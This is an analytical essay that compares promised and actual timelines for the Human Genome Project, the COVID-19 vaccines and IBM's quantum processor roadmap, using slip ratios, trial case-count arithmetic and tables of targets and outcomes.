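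Dividing the work among many centres had limits. In Collins and colleagues' experience, centres that tried to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed. Eric Lander, who ran the Whitehead Institute's genome centre in Massachusetts, doubted that twenty centres could each reach an efficient size, and five large ones ended up leading the work. From 1998 these five, which had been competing for the same grants a few months earlier, held a weekly conference call and often spent part of it discussing one centre's latest improvement.

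### Most of the sequence came late

The Human Genome Project's 1990 planners put mapping first. In the first five years, they aimed to sequence only 10 million bases of human DNA, as practice, and to develop a method that could read DNA for $0.50 a base.

By 1993 the maps were on time or early, but sequencing was too slow. Collins and Galas warned in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993) that the centres could not read the whole genome by 2005 without an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The entire American programme received about $170 million that year, against a projected need of $219 million, and funding fell short of the projections again in 1994 and 1995.

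By the end of 1994, public databases held less than 1 per cent of the human genome. That September, Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, had calculated how to speed up the work while flying home from a visit to Sulston. Sulston (2002) describes the resulting plan in *Megalomania*. Waterston's centre and Sulston's would each increase output from ten million bases a year or fewer to 200 million, and with a third group they would cover the genome in five years, starting in 1996. They would accept 99.9 per cent accuracy at first instead of 99.99 and do most of the finishing later.

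Few people disputed Waterston's arithmetic. Lander objected that the two centres should automate before they expanded. American reviewers thought a better method might turn up within three years, which would make early spending wasteful. Others feared that once a draft existed, everyone would lose interest in finishing it. Sulston's funders gave him about half of what he asked for, and Waterston received a quarter of his request for the first year.

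In 2002 Sulston still thought this caution had been a big mistake. He wrote that no miracle technology had arrived. The familiar gel method had simply become more efficient, with its cost falling from about $0.75 a base to under $0.15 in five years while the main centres' output rose twentyfold. Collins defended the caution, arguing that the newer centres had to learn to produce high-quality sequence before they tried anything quicker.

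Which side was right depends on why the cost fell. If suppliers would have produced better machines anyway, it made sense to wait, since reading a base cost about five times as much at the start of those five years as at the end. But if the centres brought the cost down themselves, by running production lines and fixing what went wrong, waiting only postponed the savings. Both happened, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

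In May 1998, halfway through the original schedule, the centres had finished 3 per cent of the genome, or 13 per cent counting clones they had read but not finished. By February 1999 they were still below 15 per cent. At the average pace from 1990 to May 1998, sequencing would have taken until the late 2040s, or until the 2240s counting only finished sequence.

Output then rose quickly. By January 2000 the twenty centres were reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock, whereas the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s had managed about 1,000 a day. These figures count raw readings, and the centres read each stretch of DNA several times. The draft they announced in June 2000 covered 90 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome, with about 150,000 gaps, and they had finished a little over a quarter of it. Less than three years later they had finished 99 per cent of the gene-containing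 part, with fewer than 400 gaps.

### Better machines or a rival company

Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Waterston gave a conference two explanations for the acceleration in late 2000. One was new sequencing machines. The other, which he introduced with a large photograph of a scowling Craig Venter, was apparently competition from Venter's company, Celera.

Venter, a former government scientist, had announced in May 1998 that he was starting a company, later named Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, which owned the company that made most laboratories' sequencing machines, put up $300 million or more. Celera would have 230 machines of a new model, which ran each sample through its own thin tube of gel instead of a lane in a slab. They needed far less human attention and worked several times faster. Venter also planned to skip the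 mapping, break up the whole genome at once and use software to reassemble it.

The public project's leaders said that they would have moved the date to 2003 anyway. Collins acknowledged to Goodman that Celera had had a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the new plan would go ahead even if the company gave up. Richard Gibbs, who ran the Texas centre, pointed out that the project had described itself as two years ahead of schedule as early as 1995. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent* (1998) traces the plan to a year and a half of consultation, which would have begun before anyone had heard of Celera. These statements all come from people with a reason to play down a competitor, and yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* records that opinion remains divided. But the 1994 proposal supports the leaders' account, since Waterston and Sulston had wanted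 to go faster years before Venter did.

Celera had a clearer effect on funding and on the draft. On 13 May 1998, within a week of the news, the Wellcome Trust agreed to double the Sanger Centre's funding so that it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. Sulston had prepared the request long before, but he told the governors that Celera made it crucial. By his account, they saw the venture as a privatisation of the genome. Stanford University's survey of funders found that the Trust's genomics spending rose from $61 million in 1998 to $121 million in 2000. American spending on the project rose by only 19 per cent over the same two years.

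The planners had scheduled the draft for the end of 2001. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed bringing it forward to the spring of 2000, which meant raising output tenfold within months. The centre directors agreed, though they worried about the odds, with good reason given how earlier attempts had gone. The new machines performed badly in their first months of heavy use, but the draft was ready by 26 June 2000, days after the end of spring, and the project and Celera announced their results together. Competition with Celera probably explains most of that hurry, but it explains less of the 2003 date, which depended on finishing the sequence, a stage Celera planned to leave out.

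The two causes overlap. Perkin-Elmer sold the new machines to the public centres while funding their rival, and Sulston thought the centres' earlier purchases had helped drive the machines' development. With either cause alone, the project would probably still have finished by the end of 2005, though perhaps not by April 2003.

Celera met its own date, announcing a draft after two years and publishing it in February 2001, but it did worse on the specification. Venter had told Congress that the sequence's accuracy would be comparable to the public standard of fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. Mardis and colleagues complained that the company's paper did not clearly label the result as a draft. Sulston (2002), in *In the Open*, found Celera's draft no better overall than the public version, although Celera had used the public project's data as well as its own. Sulston and Mardis's group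 all worked for the public project, so they were not neutral.

### The other goals

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* page lists what the project set out to do and when it succeeded. The main entries are these:

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
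| Sequencing | 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | over 1,400 million at under $0.09 | November 2002 |
| Single-letter differences between people | 100,000 mapped | 3.7 million mapped | February 2003 |
| Copies of full-length gene transcripts | no number | 15,000 | March 2003 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, 99.99% accurate | 99% | April 2003 |
| Other organisms | 4 genomes | 4, plus drafts of several more | April 2003 |

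The planners beat their goal for finding genetic differences between people 37-fold, which shows they had little idea beforehand of what would be possible. Some of their other goals had no number attached, so the planners could not miss them.

NHGRI announced in 2003 that the project had met or surpassed all its goals, which is true of the goals that remained in the plan by then. The 1990 planners had wanted to support 600 trainee scientists a year, but Collins and Galas reported in 1993 that this had proved unattainable, and they set no new figure. The original price goal of $0.50 a base also seems to have been met late. In 1993 Collins and Galas thought the centres might reach it by 1996, but $0.50 was still the usual cost in 1998, although the best centres were beating it. Revising the plan every few years helped the project take advantage of new technology, but it also removed some of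 the missed goals from the final list.

### What "finished" meant

The centres that met in Bermuda in 1996 defined a finished genome as one with no gaps and at most one error per 10,000 bases, according to *Establishing standard definitions for genome sequences* (2009). The 2003 sequence met the accuracy standard but still had gaps.

The project's leaders had publicly relaxed the standard by then. When NHGRI's advisers reviewed the new plan in September 1998, several worried that without a more detailed definition the project could simply declare itself complete in 2003. Goodman reports that the plan therefore carried a footnote defining "complete" as the part of human DNA that laboratories could stably clone and sequence with current technology. It included a warning that the centres might not finish the most repetitive regions, chiefly the centromeres, which hold the two halves of a duplicated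 chromosome together. Mardis and colleagues add that nobody had planned to sequence the centromeres when scientists first discussed the project.

The 95 per cent goal is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears in the project's final accounts of 2003, whereas the 1998 planners promised the complete sequence, subject to the footnote, and gave no percentage for the finished version. The footnote also makes the promise flexible, because it excludes any region that the available technology cannot sequence.

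Even so, the leaders kept much the same definition of "complete" from 1998 to 2003, and the centres met it early. The leaders published the exclusions when the centres had finished only about 6 per cent of the genome, and the regions they named were largely the ones still missing in 2003. The word "complete" was misleading, though, since most of the public would not have read the footnote. The day after the announcement, The Scientist called the sequence "not completely complete".

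About 8 per cent of the whole genome was still unread. In March 2022, a separate group published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y. *The human genome is, at long last, complete* (2022) puts the time spent on the last 8 per cent at almost twice that spent on the first 92, although by the dates used here it was closer to one and a half times. If the promise to Congress had been for a sequence without gaps, the slip ratio would be about 2.1. The missing regions needed new technology, because adding more of the machines that read the rest would not have been enough.

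Outsiders had doubted that the project could do even the easier part. NHGRI recalled in 2003 that many scientists were deeply sceptical in 1990. Better evidence dates from 1993, when the scientists who reviewed Waterston's request to spend some of his grant on human DNA did not believe that his methods would work on it.

### The dates for medicine

The project's leaders were less accurate in predicting when doctors would be able to use the sequence. Around the time of the draft in 2000, Collins expected genetic diagnosis of common diseases within about ten years and the first resulting treatments perhaps five years later. In 2010 he acknowledged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. There were many more tests for rare disorders caused by a single gene, but for common conditions such as heart disease, known genetic variants added little to what doctors could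 learn from a family history.

By the 2003 announcement, the hopes no longer had dates. NHGRI called for new ways to detect disease early and for the discovery "in the near future" of the hereditary contributions to diabetes, heart disease and mental illness. Its most precise goal was again based on unit cost. It wanted a machine that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000, and the industry reached that cost, or came very close, in the 2010s.

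Finding a gene had become quick. In November 1995 the Sanger Centre released the sequence of a region thought to contain BRCA2, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Within two weeks, researchers at the Institute of Cancer Research near London had confirmed one mutation in it and found five more. US regulators approved the first drug aimed at cancers with BRCA mutations, olaparib, nineteen years later, in December 2014, roughly when Collins had expected treatments to begin. Biologists had to work out what the gene does before anyone could look for a weakness in cells that lack it, and only then could chemists develop a drug and doctors test it on patients. Because each step depended on the one before, twenty laboratories could not have divided the work equally and done it all at once.

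## Overlapping the stages: how COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, partly because each stage starts only after the one before it ends. In 2020 several companies worked on the stages at the same time. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January. On 2 December, 326 days later, Britain authorised a vaccine made by the American drug company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 11 December, and a second vaccine, from the American company Moderna, a week after that. Russia and China had approved vaccines in the summer, but without results from a large trial, so December is the fairer date to use.

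### Who predicted what

The best-known estimate came from Anthony Fauci, whose government institute developed a vaccine with Moderna. In March 2020, Endpoints News' *Moderna CEO Stéphane Bancel outlines a short path for emergency use* reported his estimate that testing a new vaccine and getting it into commercial use would take 12 to 18 months in the best of circumstances. By 12 May his estimate was one or two years, according to the list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Moderna told investors in March that health workers might get its vaccine under an emergency authorisation as early as that autumn.

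Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was more optimistic, saying in late May that a vaccine could be ready by the end of October if "the stars are aligned" (The News International, *COVID-19 vaccine may be ready by October, pharma co claims*). The most optimistic forecast came from the University of Oxford, which worked with the drug company AstraZeneca. Sarah Gilbert, who led the Oxford team, said in April that its vaccine could be ready by September if everything went well.

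Outsiders expected a much longer wait. Sceptics pointed out that the mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years in the 1960s. In a 2020 survey of doctors, *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23 per cent thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) suspected that past vaccines might be a poor guide, so they surveyed 28 vaccine experts between 23 June and 5 July for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University led the group. Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, gives the average answers. The experts' best guess for when a vaccine would be available was March or April 2021 for people at high risk in the United States or Canada, and September or October 2021 for the general public. The soonest dates they thought plausible averaged February and June 2021, respectively.

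The most detailed outside forecast was *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), published in October by the Center for Global development, a Washington research institute. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and fed their answers into a computer model that simulated the progress of every known candidate thousands of times. The model put the chance of an approved vaccine at under 2 per cent by the end of 2020, 50 per cent by the end of April 2021 and 85 per cent by the end of 2021.

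The table gives the slip ratio for each prediction (below 1 is early).

| When | Who | Prediction | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Fauci | 12 to 18 months | first authorisation, 2 December 2020 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| March 2020 | Moderna | emergency use as early as autumn | US authorisation, 18 December | about 1.0 |
| April 2020 | Oxford | ready by September | British authorisation, 30 December | 1.5 |
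| May 2020 | Pfizer | ready by end of October | US authorisation, 11 December | 1.3 |
| June–July 2020 | Vaccine experts | high-risk people by March or April 2021 | first US and Canadian vaccinations, 14 December | 0.6 |
| June–July 2020 | Vaccine experts | general public by September or October 2021 | open to all US adults, 19 April 2021 | 0.6 |
| October 2020 | Center for Global Development | even odds by end of April 2021 | European Union approval, 21 December | under 0.4 |
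| 2020 | Sceptics, from mumps | four years | first authorisation, 2 December | 0.2 |

Moderna's ratio is 1.07 if autumn ends with November, and just under 1 if it ends at the winter solstice. Apart from Fauci, the builders were on time or late. The outsiders were too pessimistic, by a wider margin than the builders were too optimistic. Both vaccination dates came before even the average "soonest" guess in the expert survey.

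Fauci's figure was for commercial use, a stricter standard than a first emergency authorisation, which is why it looks overcautious in the table. All American adults became eligible for a vaccine about thirteen and a half months after he began giving the figure. Measured against that date, his forecast was right and was the best of the year.

The Center for Global Development's specification was also stricter than most. McDonnell and colleagues counted only full or conditional approvals, not emergency authorisations. The European Union gave the Pfizer vaccine a conditional approval on 21 December, even though the forecast had put the probability of this below 2 per cent. One such surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. The extra months came from the experts' answers to separate questions about the final trial, which they thought would most likely take nine months, and the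 regulators' review, which they thought would take three. Pfizer's trial took less than four months, and the FDA's review took three weeks.

McDonnell and colleagues had set out to correct for insider optimism, noting that most forecasts came from governments and companies with strong incentives to show progress. But the companies also knew how fast their trials were enrolling volunteers, and by October Pfizer was publicly naming the week in which it expected to apply.

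Experts and the public predicted similar dates. For *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) asked about 2,000 members of the public the same questions. The median American guess for general availability was August 2021, slightly closer to the truth than the experts' answer, though individual guesses varied widely.

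### The usual sequence

In the preclinical stage, developers design a vaccine and test it in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials test its safety and identify a suitable dose in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials measure the immune response in several hundred people. Phase 3 trials give thousands or tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. The company then applies to regulators for approval. Traditionally, it scales up production only once approval looks likely.

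McDonnell and colleagues collected the usual length of each stage for a relatively simple vaccine, along with their experts' forecasts for COVID-19. The last column shows the timeline for Pfizer's vaccine.

| Stage | Usual length | Experts' most likely figure | Experts' best case | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 3.3 years | 6 months | 3 months | about 3.5 months |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 4 months | 2 months | about 3 months |
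| Phase 2 | 2.2 years | 5 months | 3 months | merged with phase 3 |
| Phase 3 | 2.3 years | 9 months | 3 months | under 4 months |
| Review | not given | 3 months | 1 month | 3 weeks |
| Total | 9.4 years | 27 months | 12 months | 11 months |

Pfizer's total time was shorter than the sum of the experts' best cases for each stage. Most of its stages were slower than the best case, but it saved months by not running phase 2 separately. The company began with a small American phase 1/2 study and then amended it into a worldwide phase 2/3 trial of about 44,000 people (Pfizer, 2020), so it didn't need to close one trial, write up the results and then recruit doctors and hospitals for the next. BioNTech ran another early trial in Germany with 60 volunteers, and the two companies tried several versions of the vaccine side by side before choosing one in July.

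The bigger overlap was between testing and manufacturing. Companies usually finish testing before they prepare for mass production, because most vaccines fail. According to McDonnell and colleagues, only about 9 per cent of simple vaccines that enter preclinical work get through phase 3, so a company that built a factory for each one would waste about ten factories for every one it used. Early trials use thousands or tens of thousands of doses, and scaling up to millions normally takes several years.

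In 2020 delay was so harmful that it became reasonable to prepare factories for vaccines that might fail. Georgia Bio's *The Race is On* reports that Pfizer was converting four plants and was willing to spend $1 billion in 2020 before it knew whether its vaccine worked. The US government took on much of the risk for other companies. In May it set up Operation Warp Speed, which paid for trials, factories and doses in advance. The programme backed six main candidates using three technologies, as the Manhattan Project had backed rival ways of making bomb material. Moderna's award eventually reached about $955 million, partly to pay for a 30,000-person trial that was much larger than the company had planned. Pfizer took no development money but accepted an order for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, payable only if the vaccine was authorised and delivered.

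Regulators overlapped their work too. Normally a company submits one complete application when its trials have finished. In a rolling review, the company sends each set of results when ready, and officials read the laboratory and manufacturing data while the last trial is still running. The European regulator began a rolling review of the Pfizer vaccine on 6 October, five weeks before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Britain also used a rolling review. The FDA still put the vaccine before an outside panel in a public meeting on 10 December, by which time Britain and Canada had already approved it (Ahmed, 2020).

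### What earlier research had already done

The preclinical stage was short mainly because researchers had done much of the work before the pandemic. Other coronaviruses had caused outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. While working on MERS, scientists learned that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a good target for a vaccine, and that two small changes would hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Pfizer and Moderna both used those changes in their COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

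Both vaccines deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman described a chemical change to RNA that keeps the body from overreacting to it, and other groups had developed the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. With these methods, a company needs only a virus's genetic sequence to begin work on a vaccine. Moderna shipped its first trial doses 42 days after it had the sequence (Moderna, 2020).

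How long the vaccines took depends on where one starts counting. The same is true of the comparisons sceptics relied on. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* gives about 27 years for the Ebola vaccine, while *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* gives five years for its accelerated development. The COVID-19 vaccines took fifteen years if measured from Karikó and Weissman's discovery. But a builder in January 2020 had to forecast only the remaining time, and the earlier research had already removed much of the uncertainty.

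Success was still uncertain. No mRNA product had ever reached the market, and nobody had made a coronavirus vaccine for humans. The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed gave a well-funded candidate a 46 per cent chance of passing phase 3, and they expected the first vaccines to prevent about 61 per cent of infections. Trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines found that they prevented about 95 per cent of cases of illness. This high efficacy was partly luck, and it meant the trials could show much sooner that the vaccines worked.

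### Why the final trial was quick

A phase 3 vaccine trial usually ends on a count of infections rather than on a date. Researchers can compare the two groups only when enough people have fallen ill, so a worse epidemic gives a quicker answer. The expected number of cases is roughly

cases = people × yearly infection rate × years of follow-up

Pfizer planned its trial around 164 cases. It allowed for 17,600 usable participants in each group, assumed that 1.3 per cent of the placebo group would fall ill in a year, and supposed that the vaccine would prevent 60 per cent of cases, which leaves 0.52 per cent a year among the vaccinated. Together the groups would produce

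17,600 × (0.013 + 0.0052) ≈ 320 cases a year

so 164 cases would take about six months. Pfizer's planners noted that the trial could finish much sooner if the epidemic got worse, and it did.

By 14 November, 8 vaccinated people and 162 on placebo had fallen ill at least a week after their second dose. The researchers had followed the vaccinated group for 2,214 person-years, counting one person watched for a year as one person-year, and the placebo group for 2,222. That gives

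placebo rate = 162 ÷ 2,222 = 7.3 per cent a year

vaccine rate = 8 ÷ 2,214 = 0.36 per cent a year

efficacy = 1 − (0.36 ÷ 7.3) ≈ 95 per cent

People in the placebo group caught COVID-19 at more than five times the rate Pfizer had assumed. The researchers had counted cases for an average of only 46 days per person.

If infections had been half as frequent, the trial would have needed about 92 days per person to reach the same 170 cases. Since everyone was already enrolled, the final analysis would have come about 46 days later, at the end of December instead of mid-November. The efficacy would have been the same. With the same three-week review, American authorisation would have come in late January 2021.

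But Pfizer didn't have to wait for the full count, because its plan allowed interim analyses, in which an independent committee compares the groups early. Pfizer originally scheduled the first for 32 cases. After talking to the FDA, it dropped that analysis and raised the minimum to 62. The table shows how many cases the trial would have had at different infection rates, assuming a steady epidemic and an equally effective vaccine.

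| Yearly rate in the placebo group | Cases by 14 November | 62 cases reached | 164 cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (actual) | 170 | before 9 November | mid-November 2020 |
| 3.65% (half) | 85 | by mid-November | late December 2020 |
| 1.3% (planned) | 30 | early January 2021 | June 2021 |

At half the infection rate, Pfizer could still have applied in November using an interim result. At the rate its plan assumed, it could not have applied before January, and reaching the full count would have taken until the following summer. Infections were rising quickly that autumn, so the delays would probably have been somewhat shorter than those in the table.

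The trials' speed depended on safety data as well as infections. The FDA wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, with a median of two months' safety data after the final dose. Neither more infections nor more money could shorten those two months. Pfizer's participants received their doses three weeks apart, so half of them had to be in the trial for nearly three months before the company could apply.

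The safety requirement determined when Pfizer could apply for authorisation. On 9 September, Bourla gave a "more than 60% chance" of knowing by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, according to Fortune (2020). Pfizer announced a first analysis of 94 cases on 9 November. It might have known in October if it had kept the 32-case analysis, but the vaccine could not have been authorised then because the safety data were not due until late November, as FDAnews' *Pfizer’s COVID-19 Vaccine Won’t Be Ready for EUA This Month, CEO Says* explains. In *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla*, Bourla had expected to reach the safety milestone in the third week of November, and Pfizer applied that week, on 20 November. Pfizer had enrolled most of its participants by October, and the remaining wait was for enough days of safety follow-up to pass.

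Moderna's trial worked the same way. Moderna (2020) announced 94.5 per cent efficacy on 16 November, after 95 cases, and planned a final analysis at 151.

Infections in Britain fell so far in May that Adrian Hill, one of the leaders of Oxford's vaccine project, said there was an even chance of getting no result. The team added trials in Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading faster. In September the researchers paused their trials when a volunteer became ill, and the American trial stayed closed for about six weeks. Oxford could have met its September target only if the virus had kept spreading where the trials were running and nothing had gone wrong.

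Short trials also leave some questions open. Pfizer calculated that with 15,000 vaccinated people it had a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. In 2021 doctors found rare cases of heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines and rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. The December authorisations were for emergency use. The FDA didn't give Pfizer full approval until August 2021, so a promise of a fully approved American vaccine by the end of 2020 would have been missed by eight months.

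### The doses came late

Builders and officials promised doses as well as a discovery, and here their dates were less reliable.

| When | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Oxford and AstraZeneca: 30 million British doses by September | none by September, about half a million ready in early January |
| May 2020 | Operation Warp Speed: 300 million doses by January 2021 | about 50 million distributed by the end of January |
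| July 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech: up to 100 million doses worldwide in 2020 | cut to 50 million in November |
| Late 2020 | US officials: 20 million people vaccinated in December | fewer than 3 million by 30 December |
| December 2020 | Moderna: about 20 million US doses by the end of the month | 17.8 million |
| Early 2021 | Moderna: 100 million US doses by the end of March | reached by 29 March |

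The first promise appears in *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies*, a review written while Oxford's trials were on hold. Moderna (2020) made its December promise on the day the FDA authorised its vaccine, less than two weeks before the deadline, and still fell 11 per cent short. Its delivery figures come from its statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021).

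How late Operation Warp Speed was depends on the measure. At the end of January 2021 it had a sixth of the 300 million doses it had promised. But the country received its 300 millionth dose in late April, so the slip ratio is about 1.3, close to the ratio for Pfizer's October date. The discovery seemed to be on time and the doses late partly because people remember the discovery goal as "a vaccine in 2020", which is looser than the one Bourla named, but remember the dose goal as an exact number in an exact month.

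There was a real difference too, though. To have a vaccine in 2020, the world needed only one candidate to succeed. If six candidates each have a 46 per cent chance and are independent of each other, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.54⁶ ≈ 0.98

The real chance was lower, because most of the candidates targeted the same spike protein and could have failed together. McDonnell and colleagues used a model to estimate that Operation Warp Speed's portfolio had a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

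Failures and delays at individual companies reduced the total number of doses produced, but they did not delay the first authorisation. Operation Warp Speed ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca alone, and the United States never authorised that vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine arrived in February 2021, as the company had forecast, but a factory in Baltimore ruined about 15 million doses by contaminating them with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine when older volunteers responded poorly, and European regulators approved it only in November 2022. The American company Novavax did not receive US authorisation until July 2022. Outside Operation Warp Speed's main group, Merck gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021, and the German company CureVac withdrew its first mRNA vaccine that October after a trial found it less than 50 per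 cent effective.

The steps within a factory also depend on each other, because a plant needs working equipment, trained staff, raw materials and vials, and a shortage of any one can stop production. Nobody had made mRNA vaccines in such quantities before. Pfizer said it had cut its 2020 target partly because setting up its raw material supply took longer than expected. McDonnell and colleagues accounted for such delays in their manufacturing model by assuming that steps often take much longer than planned but rarely take much less time.

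Paying for factories early let companies start production sooner, but it did not make an untried process reliable. Companies could use a formula and the number of new cases to predict when a trial would finish. They had no similar way to make predictions about a factory that had not yet produced a good batch. Once Moderna had been producing at scale for a few months, it met its next target.

Even finished doses took time to reach people. Moderna alone had delivered 17.8 million to the US government by New Year, more than six times the number of people vaccinated with either vaccine. Officials were holding some back for second injections, and states and hospitals were still organising clinics over the Christmas holidays. The number of people vaccinated reached 20 million in late January.

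The outside forecasters were again too pessimistic. McDonnell and colleagues expected the world to take until late 2021 or early 2022 to make enough doses for its 50 million medical staff, and until September 2023 to make enough for everyone. People had received 100 million doses by early February 2021, enough to give every medical worker two, though many went to others. By the end of that year, people had received about 9 billion.

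### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine development, proposed developing vaccines in less than a third of the time the COVID-19 vaccines took. Its 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Nobody had achieved this by September 2025, when Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues published a survey of experts on the goal in *Pandemic preparedness and response*.

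Of the 85 respondents Pencelli and colleagues questioned in late 2023, about 34 per cent believed the mission would succeed and 46 per cent were sceptical. Among experts from low- and middle-income countries, 52 per cent were confident, compared with 26 per cent of those from rich countries. Many respondents complained that CEPI had not clearly defined when the 100 days begin, which would make it easy to argue later about whether a vaccine had met the goal.

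The COVID-19 trials show why the 100-day target is so hard to meet. Pfizer's final trial took 110 days from the first volunteer to the last count of cases, even though the epidemic sped it up. A company could not fit that trial into 100 days even with perfect preparation. CEPI therefore hopes to find early biological markers, such as antibody levels, that predict whether a vaccine will protect people, so that regulators could allow its use before anyone has counted infections. In Pencelli and colleagues' survey, 94 per cent of respondents thought that finding such markers within 100 days would be difficult or impossible. They were more hopeful about preparing libraries of partly developed vaccines for different families of viruses, which would help in the same way that research on SARS and MERS helped with COVID-19.

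Trials can already start much faster. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, and researchers began vaccinating people in a trial four days later because they had a candidate vaccine and a trial plan ready. The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

More than three-quarters of Pencelli and colleagues' respondents warned that factories, laboratories and trial networks would fail in a pandemic unless they had steady work between outbreaks. In August 2025 the US health department, whose funding had made much of the rapid vaccine development in 2020 possible, began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

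## Choosing the measure: IBM's quantum processors from 2020 to 2026

CEPI's critics complained that nobody had defined when its 100 days begin. IBM's first three quantum computing targets left little to dispute because each specified a number of qubits and a year, and IBM met all three on time. But IBM had also chosen the measure, and at the end of 2023 it switched to a different one.

### Qubits, gates and errors

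A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. IBM makes its qubits from superconducting circuits, cools them almost to absolute zero and controls them with microwave pulses. An operation on one or two qubits is called a gate, and a sequence of gates is called a circuit. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, a good enough quantum computer should need far fewer steps than an ordinary, or classical, computer.

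Qubits lose their state quickly, and gates sometimes go wrong. If the errors are independent,

chance of a run without errors = (1 − error rate per gate)^(number of gates)

A chip with many error-prone qubits can't run a long calculation. On a chip with 1,121 qubits, it takes about 560 gates for each qubit to interact once with a neighbour. Suppose, for illustration, that one gate in 100 fails. Only about one run in 280 then completes that single step without an error. If one gate in 1,000 fails, more than half of runs do.

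Engineers deal with errors in two ways. In error mitigation, they run a circuit many times, often with extra noise, and estimate the answer a noiseless machine would give. In error correction, they spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check repeatedly for errors during the calculation. A fault-tolerant computer corrects errors well enough to run very long circuits.

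### What IBM promised and what it delivered

IBM published its first quantum roadmap in September 2020 (IBM, 2020) and extended it in May 2022 (IBM, 2022). The December 2023 targets below come from IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023), and the April 2025 targets come from IBM's *Quantum roadmap* (2025). "Gates" means the number of gates in a circuit that the machine can run accurately.

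| Announced | Item | Specification | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2020 | Eagle | 127 qubits | 2021 | November 2021 |
| Sept 2020 | Osprey | 433 qubits | 2022 | November 2022 |
| Sept 2020 | Condor | 1,121 qubits | end of 2023 | December 2023 |
| May 2022 | Heron | 133 qubits | 2023 | December 2023 |
| May 2022 | Crossbill | 408 qubits on three joined chips | 2024 | specification replaced in December 2023 |
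| May 2022 | Flamingo | 462 qubits, with three linked into 1,386 | 2024 | specification replaced in December 2023 |
| May 2022 | Kookaburra | 1,386 qubits, with three linked into 4,158 | 2025 | specification replaced in December 2023 |
| Dec 2023 | Heron | 5,000 gates | 2024 | 2024 |
| Dec 2023 | Starling | 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits | 2029 | still planned for 2029 |
| Dec 2023 | Blue Jay | 1 billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits | 2033 | still planned |
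| Apr 2025 | Nighthawk | 5,000 gates on 120 qubits | 2025 | unveiled in November 2025 |
| Apr 2025 | Nighthawk | 7,500 gates on up to 360 qubits | 2026 | September 2026, on 120 qubits |
| Apr 2025 | Kookaburra | one module of a fault-tolerant computer | 2026 | no announcement |
| Apr 2025 | Quantum advantage | a first scientific example | 2026 | claimed in July 2026 |
| Apr 2025 | Nighthawk | 10,000 gates on up to 1,080 qubits | 2027 | now planned with 1,040 qubits |

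The slip ratios for the three chips IBM promised in 2020 are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. Heron, the smallest of the four chips it promised in 2022, is the only one of those four that IBM delivered to its original specification.

### What the qubit count left out

The dates IBM published in 2020 were much easier to keep because a qubit counts towards the total however often its gates fail. A chip that was bigger but no better could still meet its date. IBM already had a 65-qubit chip in use when it published the dates. Its engineers then had to get more control signals to more qubits without disturbing them, and to pack and cool the larger chips. This was difficult, but IBM designed the chips itself and had a plan for each step. The qubit count at least described something an engineer could check, unlike the later names of chip nodes.

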